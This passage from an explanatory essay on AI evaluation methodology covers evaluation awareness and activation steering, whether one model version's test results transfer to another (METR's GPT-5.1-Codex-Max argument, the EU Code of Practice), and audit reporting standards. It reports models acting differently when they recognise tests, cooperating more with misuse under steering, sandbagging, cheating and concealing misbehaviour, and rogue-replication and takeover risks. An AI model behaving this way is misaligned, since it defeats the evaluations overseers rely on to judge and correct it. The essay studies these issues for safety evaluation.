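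These shares show how often recognition played a part, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. cheema complains that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of this effect.

The missing estimate matters a great deal. Suppose recognition played a part in 43% of the transcripts, and the model misbehaves in 2% of the rest. Without recognition, the rate of misbehaviour across all transcripts could be anywhere from 1% to 44%, depending on what the model would have done in that 43%.

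*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that the roughly 71% of audit scenarios without internal signs of recognition are more reliable. They probably are, but looking only at those scenarios applies the discarding rule again and doesn't solve the problem. The scenarios that a model recognises are likely to be the most extreme or artificial, so the rest may contain few of the dangerous situations the audit was meant to cover. With Haiku 4.5 and its three stories, hardly anything would have remained.

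### Reducing the internal signs of recognition

Some researchers try to suppress recognition while the model runs. As a network processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers give the model pairs of texts that differ mainly in whether the situation seems to be a test, and average the differences between the activations. This gives a direction, v, that roughly represents recognition. During the evaluation, their software changes the activations at one or more layers:

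new activations = old activations − α × v

Researchers call this intervention steering, and the number α sets its strength. They run the same scenarios with and without steering and compare the model's behaviour.

The experiments for Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* followed this approach. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes text pairs that presented a scenario as either fictional or real, and features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into more interpretable parts. Steering made the model mention less often that it was being tested, and sometimes made it give more misaligned responses, which conflict with the conduct its developer intended. *Balancing rigor and utility* gives the rate of misaligned responses as 0% without steering and 8% with it.

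Steering had smaller or more selective effects on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, it led to what Anthropic called modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and had limited effects on Anthropic's other evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness* reports a similar pattern for Mythos Preview, which cooperated more with misuse but showed little change in deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

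Other researchers have found related effects in models other than Anthropic's. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering a model's awareness of being tested can change how it responds to harmful requests.

If steering removed test recognition and changed nothing else, the 8% rate for Sonnet 4.5 would estimate how it would have behaved in the same scenarios if it had not recognised them as tests. It would not estimate the rate in everyday use, where such scenarios are rare.

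### Did the intervention change something else?

The main objection to these experiments is that steering may change more than whether the model recognises the test. Adding a large enough vector in any direction disturbs a network, and that disturbance alone may make the model misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested a range of steering strengths on models from the Olmo3 and Qwen3 families. Steering in the test-like direction made the models write more often that they were being tested, but the effect varied in size between models, and steering failed at large strengths.

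To address this part of the objection, the evaluator repeats the experiment with control vectors, which are either random vectors of the same size or vectors for unrelated concepts. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of scenarios without steering, 8% with the recognition vector and 3% with random vectors. General disturbance then explains about 1 of the 6 extra percentage points, and the other 5 depend on the recognition vector's particular direction. If random vectors also produced 8%, the experiment would provide no evidence about recognition. Yang and colleagues used the same reasoning when they compared gender swaps in medical questions with harmless paraphrases.

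Anthropic raised a more specific version of the objection about Opus 4.6. Checking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model detects misuse, in real use as well as in evaluations. Suppressing the signs of recognition would then remove one of the model's normal safeguards, and the steered result would make the model look worse than it is. Random vectors can't settle this, because they are unlikely to affect that safeguard and the control would show no such effect even if the objection were right.

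thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, remarks that this hypothesis shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to use realistic misuse requests for which the model shows no internal sign of recognising a test. If the recognition vector still made the model more cooperative, it would have to be changing something else. Another control would be a vector built from pairs of harmless and malicious requests that look equally like tests. If that vector had the same effect on conduct, the evaluator couldn't credit the change to recognition.

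The Mythos Preview results give some reason to take the objection seriously. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that, across the six steering conditions, misaligned behaviour tended to be more common where measured recognition was higher. If recognition had been restraining the model, it should have been less common there. Six conditions are too few to support much, but the pattern doesn't fit a simple account in which steering removes recognition and so reveals how the model really behaves.

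Steering may also remove too little of the model's recognition that it is being tested. According to thezvi, steering Opus 4.6 reduced how often it mentioned being tested but had much less effect on unspoken recognition. The change in behaviour would then underestimate the effect of removing recognition completely.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) offers a way to check this. It uses a model built to produce a visible marker when a situation looks like a test, so researchers can see how well each intervention works. Telling the model in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker close to zero on every data set, and steering worked less well. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under test.

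This isn't enough reason for evaluators to tell models that they aren't in a test, because the marker came from special training and may respond to explicit statements more readily than a normal model's recognition does. A normal model might discount the statement or treat it as suspicious.

A different approach is to make the test so similar to ordinary use that the model has little to recognise. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, which Transformer describes, the new model responds in place of an earlier model in real user conversations. In about 0.25% of cases on coding tasks from OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

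This measures behaviour under nearly natural conditions, without modifying the network. But few ordinary conversations contain the extreme situations that safety audits stage, and finding rare misconduct takes a very large sample. An evaluator would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000.

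## When can a test of one model version stand for another?

Testers often evaluate a different version of a model from the one the public uses. A company may keep training a model while outsiders test it. The company may also add safeguards before release and replace the model a few months later. Anyone who relies on the test has to assume that the differences between versions don't matter for their question. How safe that assumption is depends on whether the question is about ability, conduct or risk.

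### What testers receive

METR's November 2025 report on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI, shows how quickly versions can change. METR received an early snapshot on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected this snapshot and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November.

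METR collected its main results after the warning, but some of its supporting evidence comes from the early snapshot. For example, both snapshots were tested on two programming projects that would each take a skilled human more than 20 hours. The final snapshot attempted each project twice and the early one three times, and every attempt failed. Two failures on a project are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence. Five failures lower that limit to 45%, but only if the early snapshot was as capable as the final one.

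Testers may also receive a version with fewer safeguards than the public one. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final snapshot and to a "railfree" version, which presumably refused less. A refusal can hide an ability, so such a version is a better guide to what someone could do with the model after getting around its safeguards, provided that removing them didn't also damage the model's skills. It is a poor guide to the public version's conduct, since it can't show how often that version refuses.

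The developer's own scores can also come from a setup that customers can't use. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on configurations that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public interface, or on its internal testing software. Similar practices are common at other leading companies.

### METR's argument about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

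METR had earlier evaluated GPT-5 for two risks. One was that AI would speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or otherwise cause a very rapid rise in capability. The other was rogue replication, in which an AI system acquires the resources to run independently of humans and evades attempts to shut it down. METR concluded that further "incremental development" of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create either risk. It counted development as incremental if the gain in capability was no larger than the step from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5 and there was no meaningful risk-relevant change in architecture or affordances (what a model can access and do, for example through its tools and permissions).

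When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max arrived, METR argued that it was such an increment. The argument has four premises:

| Premise | METR's own evidence | What came from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Incremental development from GPT-5 is unlikely to create the two risks | Its evaluation of GPT-5 | Answers to a checklist about GPT-5 |
| The new model is only slightly more capable than GPT-5 | Results on 170 tasks and the two long projects | Scores on other benchmarks |
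| Its affordances, architecture and training incentives have not changed in a way critical to risk | Little direct evidence | Statements about training and internal use |
| The test results are not misleading | Trials of other harnesses, checks for cheating, a review of the model's reasoning | Statements about hidden abilities, training pressure and known ways to raise performance |

If all four are true, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is unlikely to create the two risks. The conclusion doesn't cover other dangers, because METR didn't assess misuse, biological weapons or the model's alignment.

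METR tested the second premise most directly. The new model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, was 2 hours 42 minutes, about 18% longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. The 95% interval for the new model runs from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, which on its own would allow anything from a large decline to more than a doubling.

The comparison is more precise than this interval suggests, because both models took mostly the same tasks and much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. If the tasks happen to be easy, both estimates are too high. For example, when METR removed seven tasks it considered problematic, both models' time horizons rose by about 28%, so the ratio between them hardly changed. But METR doesn't give an interval for the ratio, so the size of the improvement remains somewhat uncertain.

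The conclusion would hold even if this measurement were fairly inaccurate. Counting cheating runs as successes would raise the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing the seven tasks as well would raise it to 5 hours 15 minutes. METR considers even 20 hours too low for a model to pose a catastrophic risk in either of the two ways. The argument is more vulnerable to an error in the fourth premise, because if the model had deliberately underperformed, its real time horizon could be well outside the interval.

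### The statements OpenAI supplied

METR introduced its checklist of developer statements with GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the measured capabilities and the results of monitoring the model's reasoning weren't misleading. Readers can't see the full checklist. Sato, answering questions about the GPT-5 report for METR on the forum LessWrong, said that METR had redacted further details and specific wording, but that none of the redactions affected its conclusions.

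For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers. The main statements were:

- Training had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, or directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The capabilities METR measured fitted the trend that OpenAI expected from the growth in training compute.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
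- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

METR assumed that these statements were true and did not verify them. They are still useful because METR can't see how OpenAI trained the model, and it is easier to hold a company to a specific written answer than to a general assurance. But several of the statements cover only what OpenAI knew at the time. If OpenAI discovered a much better harness a month later, its statement about known techniques would still have been true, but METR's estimate would be too low. The published summary also has no separate statement about architecture, although METR received more details than it published.

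METR checked the fourth premise partly by reading the model's written reasoning in 81 transcripts, with help from a monitor based on GPT-5. The monitor flagged seven runs as possible sandbagging, and METR judged all seven to be false alarms. In an earlier test, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. These results make frequent, openly planned sandbagging unlikely, but they can't rule out that the model underperformed without writing about it. METR calls its evidence on this point weak.

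### Is better memory a change in affordances?

The third premise depends partly on judgement, because someone has to decide which changes are critical to risk. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had extended context management and compaction, which let it work on whole software repositories instead of single files. Such features can matter a lot, as GPT-5.6 Sol's gain on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

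METR tested for this by running GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with OpenAI's Codex harness and with a simple harness that used automatic compaction. The model seemed to do worse with both than with METR's standard harness, and its estimated time horizon with Codex was less than an hour. These results are some evidence that the new features didn't make the model much more capable on these tasks. The evidence isn't conclusive, because METR couldn't use exactly the same tasks for the comparison and had spent much less time improving the compaction harness than its standard one. METR also suspects that Codex suits different workflows from the ones METR's tasks require.

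### From small steps to a six-month forecast

METR acknowledges a flaw in its original definition of incremental development. Whether a new model counts as an increment depends on how much more capable it is, and the only way to find out is to test it. GPT-5's successor would therefore still need to be tested, and the finding about GPT-5 would only make the results easier to interpret.

Small changes between versions also add up. If each new version had a time horizon 18% longer than the last, five updates would more than double it, even though each one would look minor.

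In the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report, METR therefore replaced the definition with a period of time. It estimated a range of plausible growth rates from OpenAI's past models and projected them forward from plausible values for the new model's time horizon. It also allowed for the possibility that OpenAI already had an equally capable model internally 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the projections for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR used 20 hours as its final upper bound and concluded that models on this trend would pose a very low risk of AI takeover over the next six months.

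This kind of claim can cover models that don't exist yet, but it relies on a trend instead of a comparison between two versions. METR excluded algorithmic breakthroughs and especially large increases in compute. Later results provide only a rough check. METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, 11.3 hours, is below both limits, but its estimate without the cheating runs is far above them. METR had also revised its tasks by then.

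### The European rule on similar models

The European Union has a formal rule for letting one model's assessment partly stand for another's. The rule is part of a code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission describes the code as a voluntary tool and says its safety and security chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models.

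In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines a "similarly safe or safer" model by comparing it with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider must also know enough about the reference model, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

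The provider then makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control. The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
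3. The provider knows of no difference, for example in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is higher.

The online and PDF editions of the Code differ. The online edition, Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the benchmarks to measure both general and risk-specific capabilities. The PDF edition doesn't, but its third condition also mentions architecture and affordances. Under that wording, giving a model new tools would clearly count as a relevant difference even if its benchmark scores stayed the same.

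A model that qualifies is exempt from several duties:

| Duty | What the provider may skip |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders | The evaluation for that risk |
| Monitoring after release | Giving outside evaluators free access to the model, including its least restricted version |
| Updating the risk report every six months | The regular update, if the model qualifies for every risk the provider has identified |
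| Publishing a summary of the risk report | The summary |

The provider still has to identify the risks, run its internal evaluations and send a risk report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The report must justify how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions. Samwald and colleagues require a wide enough safety margin where the provider lacks information or the measurements are uncertain. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or complete everything it skipped.

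The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and it applies similar mitigations to the other two, it has little extra to do for them. This is a sensible use of the rule for capabilities, because the weaker models' abilities are probably within the range the company has already tested. It is less convincing for conduct, since a less capable model may be easier to trick or more likely to make a harmful mistake.

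GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be a harder case with GPT-5 as the reference. Its time horizon is longer than GPT-5's, not "lower than or equal", so OpenAI would have to argue that the gain was minor and didn't materially increase the risk. METR's report could support that argument for loss of control, but not for biological weapons or misuse, which METR didn't assess. GPT-5 also came out after July 2025, so it would have needed a full assessment before it could serve as the reference.

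METR accepts a more capable model if it is still far from a dangerous level, whereas the Code mainly requires that the new model be no more capable than the old one. The Code's standard is better at stopping a long series of small increases in capability. It would be better still if a model that qualified through a comparison could never become the reference for the next one. The Code seems to imply this by requiring a full assessment of the reference model, but its wording doesn't explicitly exclude an assessment that the exemption shortened.

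Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any provider used the rule in 2026, because providers send their justification to the AI Office and do not have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies. A lack of public examples would therefore be weak evidence that nobody has used it.

A developer can also avoid the comparison by assuming the new model is dangerous. OpenAI treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as highly capable in biology and gave it the corresponding safeguards from GPT-5. Carrying over a finding of danger is usually safer than carrying over a finding of safety, because a mistake leads to unnecessary safeguards instead of missing ones. But the developer still has to check that the old safeguards work on the new model.

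### Two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview

Even two snapshots of the same model can get quite different scores. AISI ran two snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated network attack. One completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

One snapshot succeeded in 6 of its ten runs and the other in 3. If the snapshots were equally capable, the 9 successes would be divided between them at random, and a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.37). The results are therefore no real evidence that the snapshots differ. With 3 successes for one snapshot, the other would have needed at least 9 out of 10 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

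The results also don't show that the snapshots are equivalent. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points in favour of the lower-scoring snapshot to 60 in favour of the higher-scoring one. Using one snapshot's success rate to estimate the other's could therefore give an error of more than 50 percentage points.

Showing that two snapshots perform about equally well takes far more runs than detecting a large difference between them. If their true success rates were 30% and 60%, about 42 runs of each would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If both had the same true success rate, around 45%, about 420 runs of each would give an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than 10 points.

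This matters for the European rule, which allows only a negligible margin of error. If a provider treated "no significant difference" as "no higher", doing fewer runs would make it easier to qualify, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. The rule makes more sense if the provider first decides how large an increase would matter and then collects enough data to exclude it. The requirement for a safety margin supports this reading, but Samwald and colleagues don't specify a number.

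Whether one Mythos snapshot can stand for the other also depends on the question. Testing either one is enough to show that a version of Mythos Preview can complete the attack, but it doesn't give a precise success rate for the other snapshot or for the version that customers eventually use.

Conduct is even harder to compare between versions. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported such incidents. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. A lower rate of observed misconduct therefore doesn't establish that the new version is similarly safe.

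### What should trigger a new test

Testing every version in full would take a lot of time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risks, and a company may change its model several times in that period. Developers therefore need rules for deciding which changes require a new test. Companies that follow the Code must describe and justify their own trigger points for lighter tests, and certain changes require them to update the full assessment. METR also states conditions under which the conclusions of its argument would no longer apply.

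| Trigger | Under the Code | In METR's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Time | An updated risk report every six months for a provider's most capable models, with some exceptions | The forecast covers six months |
| Training | Lighter tests at stages of development or amounts of compute that the provider chooses | A breakthrough in algorithms or an especially large increase in compute could break the trend |
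| Changes to the model | An updated assessment if further training, new tools or more compute during use materially change what it can or tends to do | A risk-critical change in affordances, architecture or training incentives would mean that it is no longer an increment |
| Changes in use | An updated assessment if people use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way | Reliance on the model for critical safety work would contradict one of OpenAI's statements |
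| New evidence | An updated assessment after serious incidents or near misses, including those with similar models, or when better evaluation methods cast doubt on the old results | Evidence that contradicts the main results would contradict another of OpenAI's statements |

Time and training compute are the easiest triggers to apply, because a developer can observe them without testing the model, but they can miss important changes, such as a new memory system. Triggers based on material changes in capability cover such cases, but they are circular in the same way as METR's first definition, because the developer has to test the model to learn whether its capabilities have changed. The lighter tests partly solve this by serving as a first check, as long as they use the same tools, memory and token budget that users will have.

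Samwald and colleagues require a provider that deliberately changes a model to finish the updated assessment before offering the changed version on the market. For other triggers, such as an incident or a new evaluation method, the provider only has to finish within a reasonable time. Until then, people keep using a model whose old assessment may no longer be valid.

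## How do auditors keep their claims within the evidence?

Auditors know which model version and configuration they tested, but readers then apply the result to a different harness, a later version or another scoring rule. Several reporting practices make this less likely, and each guards against a particular error.

In a hypothetical case, an auditor tests version 1 of a model with harness 1 in May, and it solves 116 of 200 software tasks (58%). In October, a company that plans to run version 1 with harness 2 asks the auditor what score to expect. A regulator asks about version 2, which the developer released in September.

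### A record of the conditions

If the auditor published only the 58%, both readers might assume it applies to their case. The auditor can prevent this by recording the exact version, the date, the prompt, the harness, the limits on tokens, time and attempts, the active safeguards and the scoring rule. The regulator can then see that the score isn't for version 2, and the company can see that its own harness is different. Readers can also use the limits to judge whether a failed run might have been cut short.

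Leaving out the scoring rule can be just as misleading. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a format that asks models to pick a single correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, which requires them to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had also used an early set of questions that differed slightly, so the format may not explain the whole change. Because OpenAI had stated its format, a careful reader could tell that the tie applied only to that format.

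Some details are too sensitive to publish, such as a method for getting around a model's safeguards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, the developer can give such details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and include that party's statement in the report.

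### A small paired rerun

The auditor can answer the company's question about harness 2 without running the whole test again. They pick 50 of the 200 tasks at random and run version 1 on them with both harnesses on the same day. It solves 31 tasks with harness 1 and 37 with harness 2. Nine tasks are newly solved and three are newly failed, so the gain is 6 tasks out of 50, or 12 points. For g tasks gained and l tasks lost out of n,

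standard error = √( (g + l) − (g − l)² / n ) / n

The standard error of the gain is √(12 − 36/50) / 50, or about 6.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from −1 to 25 points. Harness 2 is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so the sample doesn't prove it.

Running harness 1 again also checks whether the service has changed since May. The model solved 30 of these 50 tasks then and 31 now, so there is no sign of a large change.

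To estimate the score on all 200 tasks, the auditor adds the 12-point gain to the original 58%, which gives 70%. With harness 1, the model did better on the 50 sampled tasks than on the full set, so the sample is probably a little easy. The raw harness 2 score on the sample, 37 out of 50 (74%), is therefore probably too high an estimate for the full set. A cautious 95% range, which also allows for luck in the original run, is 55% to 85%.

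The company's decision determines whether that range is narrow enough. If the company needs a score of at least 40%, the auditor can tell it to go ahead. If it needs 60%, the range includes both passing and failing scores, and the auditor should decline to say whether the model passes. Running the other 150 tasks with harness 2 would reduce the uncertainty to about 6 points either way, which would probably settle the question if the score stayed near 70%. AISI summarises similar advice from INESIA, the French institute for AI evaluation and security, which recommends that evaluators with limited resources first work out which decision the result should inform.

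### Choosing the analysis before the first run

An auditor can report accurate numbers and still overstate what users can expect by publishing only the best of several scores. If five prompts are equally good but chance gives each score a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the five scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average. Auditors can prevent this by writing down before the first run which prompt is the main one, how many runs there will be and how they will treat runs in which the model cheats or refuses.

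The auditor can also decide in advance how to interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to say what evidence would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this before testing, either publicly or with a credible third party. In their hypothetical example, a developer sends five conditions to the British and American government institutes before testing, and raises the model's risk level if it meets three of them. One condition is that the model scores above the human expert average on at least two benchmarks. A developer may still change its interpretation later, but it should disclose the change.

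A plan made in advance stops the auditor from choosing the most convenient result, but it doesn't make the plan's assumptions true. METR already had a standard rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated so often that METR didn't consider the resulting time horizon robust.

### Results under more than one rule

When several rules are reasonable, the auditor can publish the result under each of them. METR did this with its three treatments of Sol's cheating, and ARC Prize now does it with its two harnesses. Readers can then see whether the choice of rule matters much. When the results are far apart, the conclusion depends on an assumption that the test can't check.

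McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report results under important alternative conditions, or to say that they tested none. Readers could easily misinterpret such results, even in the paper's own example of good practice. In that example, an invented model scores 47.3% in the standard setup, 52.6% with a better harness, and 63.7% with the better harness, a larger budget and the best of five answers. The last step changes both the budget and the number of answers, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed to the 11-point gain. The 63.7% is a valid result for that combination, but estimating the effect of the budget alone would require another run.

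A long list of results also lets readers pick the one they like best. Auditors can reduce this risk by naming a main rule in advance and presenting the others as alternatives to it.

### What the standards ask for

Most reporting standards concentrate on the conditions of the run. STREAM, the standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is unusual because it also covers conditions that nobody tested. If the developer tested only an earlier or altered version of the model, it must estimate how that version's capability differs from the released version's to get full marks. The developer also has to say how performance might improve over the next three to six months and, if it plans to release the model's weights, add a prediction for the next 12 to 24 months.

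These requirements are useful because they make developers address a gap that readers would otherwise fill with their own assumptions. However, McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established method for estimating the difference between versions, and they accept a brief description in words. A sentence such as "the released version is slightly more capable" could therefore receive full marks without an error range or a supporting test result.

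Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) take a more cautious approach in *Audit Cards*, asking auditors to state their assumptions and the conditions under which a result stops being a good guide. These conditions, called obsolescence criteria, include substantial further training, a change in the system's components or a new context of use. The regulator in the invented case can use them to decide when to stop relying on the score for version 1, but not to estimate a score for version 2.

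The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires the provider of a leading model to document its evaluations and explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The provider must also state the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

*Eval Factsheets* (2025) offers a questionnaire for describing evaluations, with sections on context, scope, structure, method and alignment. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends stating the contexts the results apply to, including the kind of user the test represents.

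Guidance from 2026 leaves much of this question open. The International Network's guide for outside evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), excludes both agent tests and the interpretation of results. For agent tests, it refers evaluators to other documents, including NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST AI 800-2 as a draft of voluntary practices, open for comment until the end of March 2026.

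| Standard or guide | What it asks about the run | What it asks about untested conditions |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues | Versions, safeguards, prompts, tools, limits, number of runs | An estimate of the difference between the tested and released versions, and a near-term prediction |
| Audit cards, by Staufer and colleagues | Scope, method, access, resources | Assumptions, limitations and obsolescence criteria |
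| *Eval Factsheets* | The design of the evaluation | None of the five headings is specifically about them |
| EU Code of Practice | Evaluations and their results | Conditions under which the justification for accepting the risks would fail |
| NAAIMES | Practices for outside evaluators, but not for agent tests | Interpretation of results is out of scope |

### What evaluators actually report

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM's 23 criteria. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were among the most detailed available. For 16 of the criteria, at least one report met the requirement at least partly. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what evidence would have overturned the conclusions.

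All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison measures developers' existing habits rather than compliance with a standard they knew about. Three reports are also too few to represent the industry, and practices may have improved since. But the missing items are important for judging untested conditions. Without details of elicitation, for instance, readers can't judge whether a better harness might have raised the score.

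Obsolescence criteria seem to be equally rare. Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, none of which stated any. Eighteen of the reports acknowledged limitations, usually in general terms, but only 12 stated assumptions. Governance documents did little to encourage better reporting. Only two of 21 laws, policies and other frameworks called for reports to disclose the auditors' access and resources.

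*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger survey that covers public benchmark results of all kinds. It combines about 102,000 results for 5,816 models in one database and checks whether each combination of model, benchmark and metric came with the basic settings needed to repeat the run. These were only the temperature and the limit on answer length for an ordinary benchmark, but agent tests also required the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits.

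At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases. For the 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. No record linked to a plan registered in advance.

These figures may overstate how much evaluators leave out. Reuel and colleagues collected much of the data with software, and they note that a field can be empty because nobody captured the information. A setting that appears only in the text of a long PDF could therefore count as missing. But a reader who relies on the public record also lacks that information, and can't compare two scores without searching for the original documents.

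The survey also shows that independent measurements of the same thing can rarely be compared, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 94 of the 181 groups where several organizations had reported the same metric. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

### How accountants report on projections

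Accountants face a similar problem when a company asks them to report on next year's profits. An international standard, ISAE 3400 (*The Examination of Prospective Financial Information*), treats this work separately from the audit of past accounts. It also distinguishes a forecast, which uses the managers' best estimate of what will happen, from a projection, which uses hypothetical assumptions about events that may never happen, such as the opening of a second factory.

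The accountant makes a separate statement about each part of a projection. For the assumptions, the accountant normally gives only negative assurance, which is a statement that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the assumptions are an unreasonable basis for the projection. The accountant doesn't need evidence that a hypothetical assumption will come true, but must check that it suits the purpose of the projection and isn't clearly unrealistic. The accountant also gives an opinion on whether the company prepared the projection properly from its assumptions. They give no opinion on whether the company will achieve the projected results, and warn readers that the actual results will probably differ.

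An AI auditor could divide up the estimate for harness 2 in the same way. They would confirm that 58% plus a 12-point gain makes 70%. They would state their assumption that the gain on the 50 tasks is typical of the other 150, and explain that they drew those 50 at random. They would not promise that a full run would produce 70%.

The analogy with accounting has limits. An AI auditor can often check a projection by running the model under the new condition, while an accountant has to wait for next year's results. When a rerun takes only an afternoon, it is much better than a carefully qualified opinion.

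In other respects, the AI auditor is worse off than an accountant examining a profit projection. Readers can compare the projection with the actual profits once the year ends, but if a developer has retired a model, nobody may ever learn what it would have scored with another harness. Accountants also have agreed rules for preparing financial statements, which projections generally have to follow too. Evaluators have no comparable rules for estimating an unmeasured score, so it's less clear what it would mean to prepare an estimate properly.

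Under ISAE 3400, the company's managers are responsible for the projection and an outside accountant examines it, but an AI evaluator often makes both the measurement and the projection. METR based its six-month forecast for OpenAI's models on its own measurements, and no second auditor examined the assumptions in its report.

AI evaluators may also have less independence. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve the published report. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information. METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

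### One case in four wordings

The auditor in the invented case can answer the company with any of the first three wordings in this table, but not the fourth.

| Kind of claim | Wording |
|---|---|
| Measured score | "On 12 May, version 1 solved 116 of 200 tasks (58%) with harness 1, one attempt per task and a limit of 2 million tokens. A task counted as solved if the code passed our hidden tests." |
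| Rerun | "On 14 October, version 1 solved 37 of 50 randomly chosen tasks with harness 2 and 31 with harness 1, a gain of 12 points (95% interval: −1 to 25)." |
| Estimate | "With harness 2, version 1 would solve about 70% of the 200 tasks (range: 55% to 85%). We assume that the average gain on the other 150 tasks is similar to the gain on the 50 we ran." |
| Unsupported claim | "Harness 2 adds 12 points, so version 2 would score at least 70%." |

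Auditors can write "would solve" instead of "solved" to show that a result is an estimate and nobody has observed it. A sentence such as "version 1 scores 70% with harness 2" doesn't show whether the result was observed or estimated, and readers will probably take it as a measurement.

The unsupported claim makes three mistakes. It treats the 12-point gain as exact, although the interval includes zero. It applies a gain measured on version 1 to version 2, which may have different weaknesses. It also assumes that version 2 would score at least 58% with harness 1, which nobody has tested. Adding "probably" or "we believe" would make the claim sound more modest, but it would still have no evidence about version 2 to support it.

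The auditor should also say whether a claim concerns the model or the complete system. This distinction greatly affected reliability in the analysis by Hardy and colleagues. The measured score in the table is for version 1 with harness 1. If the auditor wrote only that "version 1 can solve 58% of such tasks", readers might wrongly expect the same score with any harness.

### When nothing is known about the newer version

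The regulator's question about version 2 is harder. Suppose the auditor has no access to version 2, and nobody has published any scores for it. The auditor could answer:

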